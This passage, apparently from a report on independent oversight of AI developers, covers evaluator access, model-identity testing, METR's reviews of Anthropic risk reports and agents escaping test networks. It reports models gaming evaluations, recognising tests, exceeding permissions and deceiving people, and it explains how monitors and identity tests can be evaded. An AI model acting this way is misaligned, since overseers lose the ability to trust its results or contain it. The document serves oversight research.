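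Researchers had proposed controlled access of this kind by 2022. Casper, Ezell and colleagues also supported it in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), arguing that queries alone can mislead an auditor, do not let the auditor study a system's parts separately and give little help in finding the cause of a failure. Developers have since given evaluators somewhat more access. OpenAI, for example, has given METR and Apollo Research raw reasoning text since GPT-5. This still counts as black-box access in the 2026 taxonomy because the evaluator sees only text that the model produces. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

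They propose three access levels, which specify what an evaluator receives. Each level includes the ones before it. The assurance levels described earlier instead indicate how much confidence an audit supports.

| Level | Access to the model | Main information | Time | Standard in the EU Code, on the authors' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several checkpoints and a helpful-only version; reasoning text; filters on or off | System prompt; outline of training data; the developer's statements about its own tests; design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice, the minimum |
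| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; control of sampling; log-probabilities; filter responses | Detailed test methods; tool and sampling settings | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients and custom training objectives; full access to filters | Full internal test reports and transcripts; detailed breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

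In practice, evaluators have often had less access than even the first row describes. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, evaluators can usually run the tests they already have, but can't design new ones or repeat those that broke. Log-probabilities could make up for some of the lost time, because evaluators need fewer samples for the same precision. Extra documents would not help much if evaluators don't have time to read them. Documents also can't replace access to the model when the monitor is looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. Backdoors are very hard to find through queries, even with the complete training data.

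### What a failed test leaves open

A model that breaks into a well-protected test network without cheating is capable of doing so, but a failure shows only that the model failed with the prompts, tools and budget it was given. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from UK AISI's simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI advises evaluators to report such a score as a lower bound.

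Test results also depend on the harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and decides what happens after an error. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber tests when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model could keep track of the important parts. A monitor using a simpler harness would have measured lower capability. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent, when they test its models' capabilities. The company has a stake in how outsiders test its models, but following this advice makes an alarming result more likely.

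The number of attempts also limits what evaluators can conclude from a negative result. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task, the rule of three puts its success rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. At a true rate of 1%, the model would fail all 100 attempts 37% of the time, but an attacker who made 500 attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. For this reason, OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost of a successful attempt as well as the success rate.

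A monitor can strengthen a negative result by also testing easier steps of the task. A model that can't complete any stage of a cyberattack, even with hints, is probably further from completing the full attack than one that fails only at the last stage. If the model fails the easier steps too, the monitor can report that it fell well short under strong testing. This is more useful than reporting only that the model failed the full task, but it's still a weaker claim than saying the model can't do it.

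Tests of safeguards have the same asymmetry. One successful attack disproves the claim that nobody can get past the filters, but a failed attack shows only that this attacker couldn't. UK AISI's experts found a single method that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden cyber content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex to build a harness that kept the bypass in place across messages. A team that typed prompts by hand might have missed the method and reported the safeguards as sound.

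To test whether a new model is more capable than the last, a monitor should keep the tasks, tools and budget fixed, even though a shared harness may suit one model better. In its guide, OpenAI asks evaluators to state which kind of claim a test is meant to support, since a fair comparison can be a poor estimate of the most a model can do.

### When the model cheats

A model can also pass a test without the ability the test was meant to measure. It may have seen the answers in training, or exploit a flaw in the scoring. METR measures a model's capability by its 50% time horizon, which is the time humans need to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.4 initially appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of its successes came from cheating, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

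In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model tested in the same harness. In one task, the model found hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
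|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

A cheating attempt doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it. When METR left these attempts out, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

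METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible but depends partly on the developer's own results. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

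### Re-running the developer's own tests

A monitor can rarely repeat all of the developer's evaluations, but it can check a sample using the method from the previous section. It draws tasks at random from the developer's locked list of tasks, settings and results, and reruns them on the same checkpoint with the same harness. The monitor should compare overall rates, because models often answer the same prompt differently and a few changed results prove nothing.

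Suppose a developer reports that a model solved 10% of 1,000 dangerous tasks, and the monitor reruns 100 of them. If the report is right and the results are independent, the monitor has about a 4% chance of seeing 16 or more successes, so 16 is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. If the true rate is 20%, the monitor has an 87% chance of reaching the threshold. If it is 12%, the chance is only about 14%, so a rerun of this size will usually miss a small understatement.

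Rerunning a developer's test doesn't establish whether the test was any good. If the developer used a weak harness, a monitor using the same harness will get the same low score. If the developer tried ten settings and reported the least alarming result, a rerun with that setting will confirm it. The monitor therefore needs a list of all the runs, including any the developer didn't report, and should repeat some tasks with a stronger harness. It should also check a sample of the transcripts for refusals, cheating and unsolvable tasks.

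Some tests require more resources than most outsiders have. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it fine-tuned the model for dangerous biology and cyber tasks to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. OpenAI judged that few outside organisations had the infrastructure or expertise to do this, so it asked assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed its procedure in response and explained which recommendations it had rejected. Such a review can find a flaw in an experiment, but the reviewers have to trust the results the company gives them. Sometimes the company gives an evaluator only an attestation. Charnock and colleagues mention one in which OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

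### Checking that the tested model is the deployed one

A test result applies to the version of the model that was tested. A developer could give the monitor an unusually cautious version, or could change the product after the test without intending to deceive anyone. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend that findings expire when their key assumptions no longer hold. A monitor therefore needs a way to tell whether the model it tested is the one the public is using.

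*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source, to compare a public service with a reference model. The monitor sends the same prompts to both and collects several replies from each. It then checks whether replies from different sources resemble each other less than replies from the same source do.

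For any two replies to a prompt, let k be the number of positions at which they contain the same token (or the same character, if the service returns only text). If x and x′ are replies from the reference and y and y′ are replies from the service, the distance between the two sources is

D = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

Suppose two replies from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, and two replies from different sources agree at 9. Then D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the sources were identical, D would differ from zero only by chance. To find out how large D can get by chance, the monitor can pool all the replies, split them at random into two groups and recalculate D, repeating this many times. If random splits almost never give a D as large as the original, the two sources probably differ.

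In simulations with 25 prompts from Wikipedia and about ten replies to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a change. The changes included hidden watermarks and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run. The test almost always detected a completely different model but was poor at detecting the mildest form of quantisation. In a separate experiment, it had a better than even chance of detecting fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 examples. This is encouraging for safety monitors because a developer that wanted to show them a more cautious version of its model would probably make it by fine-tuning.

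Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. The outputs of 11 services differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and some differed more than a different model's would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested. All of its services passed. The researchers disclosed his connection to the company and said that none of the companies had learned of the work before publication.

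A safety monitor can use this method without published weights by saving replies from the model it tested and comparing them later with the public product's replies. Both must run with the same settings, so a monitor that tested the model without filters should also collect a reference sample with the filters on.

Later work has found more serious mismatches. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. The researchers tested 24 of the resellers' endpoints by comparing replies to specially written questions with the known response patterns of different models, and 11 failed. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that matching replies are evidence of a model's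 identity, not proof, and that a pass holds only for the period of the test. They studied three resellers closely, and a reseller that wants to save money has different motives from a developer that wants to pass a safety test.

These tests can also wrongly reject an honest company's claim. Coding agents often run the same model with different instructions or with reasoning switched off. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that three existing tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, rejected every honest service that had switched reasoning off. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services based on one model with only its default setting, their own measurements gave false alarms in 68.6% of audits. Comparing the same services with all nine permitted settings reduced the rate to 1.4%. Collecting more data made the first method worse, because harmless differences are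 also easier to detect in a larger sample. Lu and colleagues propose listing the permitted settings in advance and accepting the claim only if a single one of them explains all the evidence. These results are from their own study, and several members of the team work for StepFun, an AI developer.

Long conversations cause false alarms too. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) describes genuine models that fail identity tests because their earlier replies in a conversation influence later ones, while the reference replies come from a fresh conversation. It proposes giving the official model the same conversation history before comparing answers. A monitor that applied this to an AI agent would have to save the agent's full history.

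A dishonest company could pass such tests in several ways. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that when a service answered only a fifth of queries with a quantised model, the two-sample test did no better than chance. A company could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes another test, which ranks each reply from the service among about 100 replies from the reference model. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common. But as *DiFR* (2025) explains, both tests check whether replies are statistically consistent with a model, so neither can show that the model produced any particular reply.

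The monitor can make evasion harder by drawing its prompts from ordinary use, sending them from ordinary accounts and repeating the test at unpredictable times. Log-probabilities would make small changes easier to see, but they vary somewhat between computers, and the monitor would need a reference copy of the model. Cai and colleagues regard secure hardware, which can report which model it is running, as the most robust solution if companies adopt it.

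### Volkswagen's emissions software

A monitor can test the right product and still get the wrong answer if the product behaves differently during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that did this for years. In an American laboratory test, the car stands on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, the cars' software recognised the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The emission controls worked fully during a test, but the software made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

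The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on ordinary roads. The university's team fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them through cities, on motorways and in the mountains. The team reported in May 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had met the standard in the laboratory, and more laboratory tests would have given the same result. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road, so the instruments or routes were unlikely to have caused the Volkswagens' high readings.

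The road tests showed that something was wrong but not what caused it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted to the cheating software in September 2015, 16 months after the university's report, and only after regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models for sale without an explanation.

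The most useful part of the method for AI is comparing the same product under test and in ordinary use. This is harder with AI because a diesel car emits nitrogen oxides whenever it runs, while a model may do something dangerous in only a few of its millions of sessions. Engineers also wrote Volkswagen's software deliberately, whereas an AI model could learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, so the developer might be deceived as well.

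### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Apollo and OpenAI measured its effects in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, September 2025). They trained OpenAI's reasoning models to consider rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking instructions or hiding information, before acting. In tests unlike those used in training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found evidence that such reasoning itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model's reasoning treats the situation as real.

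In a newer test, Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead to the removal of its abilities or block its release, which gave it a reason to sandbag, or deliberately do badly. OpenAI reports that the model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its behaviour, compared with none in the control condition. The model may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have done well because it recognised the test. Written reasoning can't settle this, because a model might also recognise a test without writing that down.

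Testers can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from real tasks and connecting them to working tools, but this can make the model harder to contain. In July 2026, UK AISI gave agents live internet access to bring conditions closer to a real attacker's, and switched off the filters to measure the agents' full ability. OpenAI (2026) reports that in 19 cases, models from OpenAI and another company went beyond the test network. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another agent had left publicly accessible and opened accounts with outside companies. UK AISI noticed the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour.

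In another accident, an OpenAI model broke into a real website, apparently mistaking it for part of a test. The security company Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but had mistakenly left them connected. The invented name of a target happened to match the site's address. A small monitor that wants realistic tests with the filters off has to pay for containment good enough to prevent such break-ins.

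With data from real use, the monitor would not need to simulate it. The monitor could count how often a model misleads users or gets around restrictions in ordinary sessions, then compare this with the rate under test, much as the West Virginia team compared cars' emissions on the road with their emissions on rollers. According to METR, OpenAI found relevant incidents by monitoring its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol. But if a behaviour occurs in one session in 10,000, the monitor would have to sample about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of including at least one case, and might still fail to recognise it. The sessions may also contain private information, the developer usually holds the logs, and the evidence arrives only after the model has had a chance to do harm.

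Examining a model's internals could reveal what its written reasoning leaves out. Researchers can train a probe, a simple program that reads the model's activations, to recognise when the model treats a situation as a test. They can then suppress that signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and reported in the system card that the model misbehaved somewhat more often with the signal suppressed. Fine-tuning a model on correct answers is another check on sandbagging, because the training should make it harder for the model to score low on purpose.

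On models with public weights, methods that read or alter a model's internal activations have found harmful behaviour that queries missed. Their error rates on the most advanced models are largely unknown. Researchers train a probe, a classifier that reads these activations, on examples they understand, so it may fail on a kind of deception they have never seen. Suppressing one internal signal can also disturb others, which makes any change in behaviour harder to explain.

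GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, which METR finds somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, since training could have taught the model to avoid detection. METR says that ordinary testing before release can't rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

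## Reviewing a developer's own risk report

A developer knows things about its model that outsiders can't learn by testing it, such as what behaviour its training rewarded and how often staff have caught the model misbehaving. Some developers now put part of this knowledge into a risk report, which explains why they believe a particular danger is low. A monitor can then look for faults in the argument and ask for the evidence behind it.

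METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports in roughly the same way. A small team reads the unredacted report, studies selected internal material, and asks Anthropic questions in a shared Slack channel. METR then shows Anthropic a draft of its review, Anthropic revises the report, and METR publishes a list of agreements and disagreements. The first three reviews each took four to ten weeks.

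METR judges separately whether Anthropic has provided enough information for a claim, whether the reasoning supports it, and whether METR agrees with it. It can therefore agree with a claim while finding that Anthropic has not established it. METR calls an objection critical if it would make METR reject the report's main conclusion. It raised no critical objections in these three reviews.

This kind of review starts from the dangers the developer chose to discuss. The monitor can point out omissions, but it doesn't build its own risk estimate from scratch.

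### The 2025 pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful action a model takes on its own that contributes substantially to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning a future model's training data. For Claude Opus 4, the conclusion rested on three claims: the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

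METR could check the first claim against its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete. The other two claims depended mainly on Anthropic's tests and on facts about its training. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review, sample data from its tests for harmful behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that the model fell below a threshold for dangerous autonomy. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of the model.

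METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. Another was that training had not penalized the model for writing about deception or cheating in its reasoning text. Such a penalty could teach a model to stop mentioning its bad intentions without giving them up, and a monitor reading the text would then see nothing wrong.

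Anthropic first answered that its training had put only negligible pressure on the reasoning text. When METR asked for details, the company looked further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's questions exposed this error without any need to inspect training code. But Anthropic did the investigation and reported the result itself, so the episode is little evidence of whether questions would expose a developer that was lying.

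METR had to rely on Anthropic's word for other answers. Anthropic shared an estimate of the increase in effective compute from an earlier model to Opus 4. Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. The estimate mattered because part of Anthropic's case was that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. Anthropic explained its method, but METR could not directly verify the figures. METR also could not confirm Anthropic's statement that no employee had reported a sabotage-related breach of the company's safety policy.

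METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the reasoning text. Anthropic argued that a model with a hidden motive would have to plan its deception in writing, where somebody would probably notice. METR replied that a model might conceal a goal out of something like instinct, especially if training had discouraged it from writing about such goals. It might also recognise a test without writing about it. METR therefore thought Anthropic was overconfident about its tests for harmful behaviour, but still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because of experience with earlier models and the model's limited abilities.

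Anthropic also asked METR to comment on its redactions. METR considered how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic stated publicly that it had shared the compute estimate with METR. Readers can't see the estimate, but they know that it exists and that METR relied on it.

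### Claude Opus 4.6

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. For the review, Anthropic gave METR five passages it had redacted from the public version of its report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Some of the answers removed or weakened an objection. Anthropic had scanned its training environments (the simulated tasks on which it trains a model) for rewards that might encourage the model to seek power. METR thought the report gave too little information about the scan. Anthropic then told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and that people had checked whether these looked more worrying than the rest. METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor, although it knew about the human check only from Anthropic.

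Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In another answer, it told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about this skill, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

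METR could compare Anthropic's account of the model's character with its own test results. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR had used different infrastructure and ways of detecting cheating for the two models. On a separate set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR mostly accepted that Anthropic's efforts to give the model a good character had worked, but it suspected that the company's tests had missed other, similar bad behaviour.

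METR disagreed most strongly with Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the company's tests. METR marked its own view as "uncertain", because the model could probably recognise that the test scenarios were artificial and Anthropic had not studied closely enough how that affected the model's behaviour. METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

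METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic attributed four of the five redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic should also have cited operational security for the fifth. METR accepted all five redactions, though it thought the company could have published some information from one passage with little downside. None of the redacted text had much influence on METR's conclusions.

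Judging redactions in this way covers only what the developer wrote in its report. Anthropic told METR a good deal in correspondence that never appeared in the report, and METR did not assess whether the company should have included it. A developer could therefore justify every redaction and still keep an awkward fact from the public by mentioning it only in a private message.

### Automated research

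METR's third review focused on the same survey. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was therefore very low. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to settle the question, so the company relied mainly on its employees' opinions.

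METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic shared the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, an internal review and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR could therefore examine the questions itself, and they were a weak basis for the claim. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which did not distinguish an employee who put the chance at 45% from one who put it at 0.1%.

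The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff were told at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that staff could accurately judge how AI affected their work, because its own experiments with software developers had shown how hard this is.

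Of the 16 employees, three at first thought it likely that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted these five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence with METR, it disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 participants had put the chance below 50%, some only after the follow-up, and one had not answered.

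METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. An employee may find it harder to defend an alarming answer to a colleague than to tick a box. METR would have needed the original messages or private interviews with the five to determine whether they had been pressured.

METR also objected that AI could be dangerous well before it replaces researchers completely. If AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress could still become much faster. METR returned to this question in an exercise at Anthropic from August to October 2026. The company redacted so much from the exercise that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that METR's work would be harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI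 Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

When METR (2026) presented its original review of the February report, it wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating research in a key field. The second reason would not apply to a model that a developer uses only internally.

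METR published two versions of this review. The first covers the risk report as METR received it, and the second accounts for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends the first, which seems sensible because readers who saw only the second would not learn that Anthropic had misreported a survey central to its case.

In the February report, Anthropic summarised its internal evidence and made no specific redactions for METR to judge. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published more. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of either 2026 review, but did not use it. It let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if one had not appeared.

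### The Frontier Risk Report

A review of one company's argument can't show how large a risk is across the industry. METR announced in its *Progress Report* (2025) that it wanted to assess the near-term danger of people losing control of advanced AI anywhere in the industry. It published the resulting *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026. The report covers 16 February to 16 March 2026, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

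This time METR built the argument itself. It asked whether AI agents inside these companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. METR divided the question into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether safeguards would stop them). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence behind each answer.

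| Question | Tests and public evidence | Information from the companies | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Six benchmarks; eight open-ended challenges, including an attempt to hack METR's own infrastructure; reports of performance in real use | How staff use AI agents | Agents could complete some software projects that take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent |
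| Motive | Cheating in METR's tests; published incidents | Unpublished incidents; incentives in training; results of the companies' own adversarial tests | Agents often deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish hard tasks; outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no extreme attempt to gain long-term power |
| Opportunity | Performance on four benchmarks without written reasoning; experiments on misleading reasoning | Design of the models; statements about training; details of monitoring systems | The best models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so reading it would probably work; monitoring systems varied in quality |

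METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months as the agents improved.

The last row of the table shows how METR could combine a test with information it had to take on trust. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning text to look readable, and gave it details of their models' design. METR concluded from these details that the models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. If this is right, a model should do much worse on hard tasks without written reasoning, and testers can measure that. The same test can't show whether the companies had trained the text to look innocent.

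METR wrote its private reports and cleared confidential facts with the companies, but it did not need their approval for the public report as a whole. It sent them a draft a week before publication, then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

METR says it did not design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account. Any company could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its confidential information, so readers can't tell from the four companies named whether a fifth started the process and left. METR marked redactions in the text only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. It also avoided comparing companies and left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main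 assessment. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and acknowledges that this affected the terms of the pilot and its decisions along the way.

These concessions probably made the public report milder. They give readers little reason to doubt its alarming finding, that small rogue deployments were plausible, because METR published it despite them. Readers have more reason to doubt the reassuring part of the conclusion, which depends partly on what the companies told METR about their safeguards. METR said it knew of no unmarked redaction that was important to its conclusions, but this covers only information it had received.

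### Looking for contradictions

A monitor often can't confirm an internal fact directly, but it can check whether several accounts of it agree. Suppose a developer says it never penalised a model for writing about cheating. The monitor first gets this answer in writing, so the developer can't adjust it later. It then asks an engineer who worked on the training and hasn't seen the answer. It can also ask for the training settings and messages staff wrote at the time. Finally, it can look at runs in which the model cheated and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the cheating.

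When a developer's accounts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the contradiction often shows where to look next. METR found the misreported survey result partly by comparing three accounts, all from Anthropic. The risk report stated that none of the 16 participants thought the model met the threshold, but the system card, the technical document that Anthropic published with the model, recorded that five had at first answered otherwise. Anthropic's private answers then revealed the missing response.

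METR tried to check Anthropic's answers to the pilot checklist by interviewing employees. It asked to speak to people who had not seen the answers, and Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal Slack. METR could also contact other employees privately. By the time it published, it had managed to interview only one person, whose answers did not substantially conflict with the checklist. METR had also asked Anthropic to let employees read the checklist answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

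One interview can't add much. Suppose the company's answer is false, one in five of the relevant employees knows this, and anyone who knows would tell the monitor. Interviewing one randomly chosen employee would expose the falsehood 20% of the time, and interviewing ten would expose it 89% of the time. If a reader initially thought the answer was 80% likely to be true, one interview without a contradiction would raise that probability to 83%, and ten would raise it to 97%.

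Ten interviews have this value only if the employees know the facts from their own work. If they all learned them from the same mistaken summary, they will repeat the same mistake. If their managers have told them what to say, or if nobody who knows the truth volunteers, the interviews may provide no evidence. An internal review that relies on the risk report's figures also can't confirm those figures, even if its writers are honest and critical. A developer that controls every source can make them all agree, so a monitor can't tell from their agreement alone whether the claim is true.

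A monitor can partly address this by choosing interviewees itself from a list of everyone who worked on the matter, and by asking for records that staff made before anyone planned a review. It can also give more weight to sources outside the developer's control, such as its own tests, another evaluator's results or reports from the public. Such sources persuaded METR to accept the conclusion about automated research after it had found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

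### What happens when the stakes rise

An optimistic view is that a detailed risk report and moderate access give outsiders a reasonably accurate picture, as long as the company and its staff don't lie outright. The three reviews offer some support for this. Anthropic told METR about the pressure on the reasoning text, the failed scans, the flawed experiments and the missing survey answer, each of which weakened part of its case or exposed a mistake. A company trying to deceive METR would probably have withheld at least some of this. Outright lies would also have required several employees to tell the same false story, and one of them might later have contradicted it.

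But METR agreed in all three cases that the risk was low, so Anthropic had fairly little to lose by being candid. A company would face a harder choice if an honest answer meant delaying its best model while a competitor released one. In the inspection games described earlier, this means the company would gain more from a violation, but the monitor would be no more likely to detect it. Where the agreement allows, the company might also withdraw from the review or veto its publication instead of lying.

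Staff can also mislead a monitor without lying. Everyone who answered Anthropic's survey may have been sincere, and the company may have believed its own summary, but the wording of the questions made a reassuring result more likely. METR noticed this because it saw the questions. If Anthropic had shared only the results, the survey would have looked like stronger evidence. A monitor therefore needs the raw material behind staff's conclusions, even if nobody lies.

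Brundage and colleagues rate METR's review of the pilot at about AAL-1, the assurance level at which auditors can't detect intentional concealment. That seems to fit the later reviews too. Such reviews are good at finding weak arguments and honest mistakes, but their conclusions deserve less confidence the more reason the developer has to hide something.

METR has since proposed that developers produce better evidence. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes how developers could work with METR to gather that evidence and share it with the public. METR's earlier reviews show why it would want each of the proposal's three parts.

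The part on alignment covers incidents inside the company and whether training may be suppressing signs of worse behaviour. In the pilot, METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into documenting incidents and sharing them with reviewers, to make any statement that staff had found no worrying incidents more convincing.

The part on control covers whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught. METR had advised Anthropic to test its own review processes by attacking them, and to extend monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. If the monitored 10% was a random sample of sessions, monitoring had at most a 10% chance of catching any single bad session.

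The third part is about how much AI speeds up the company's own research. After criticising the staff survey, METR had suggested tracking measures such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs. A developer can still report these figures selectively, but a monitor can check some of them against records the developer doesn't control, such as a supplier's bills for computing power.

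## Reconstructing an incident from logs

After an incident, a monitor can start from a known event and try to establish what happened. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they did and why.

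Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, but didn't pay them. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

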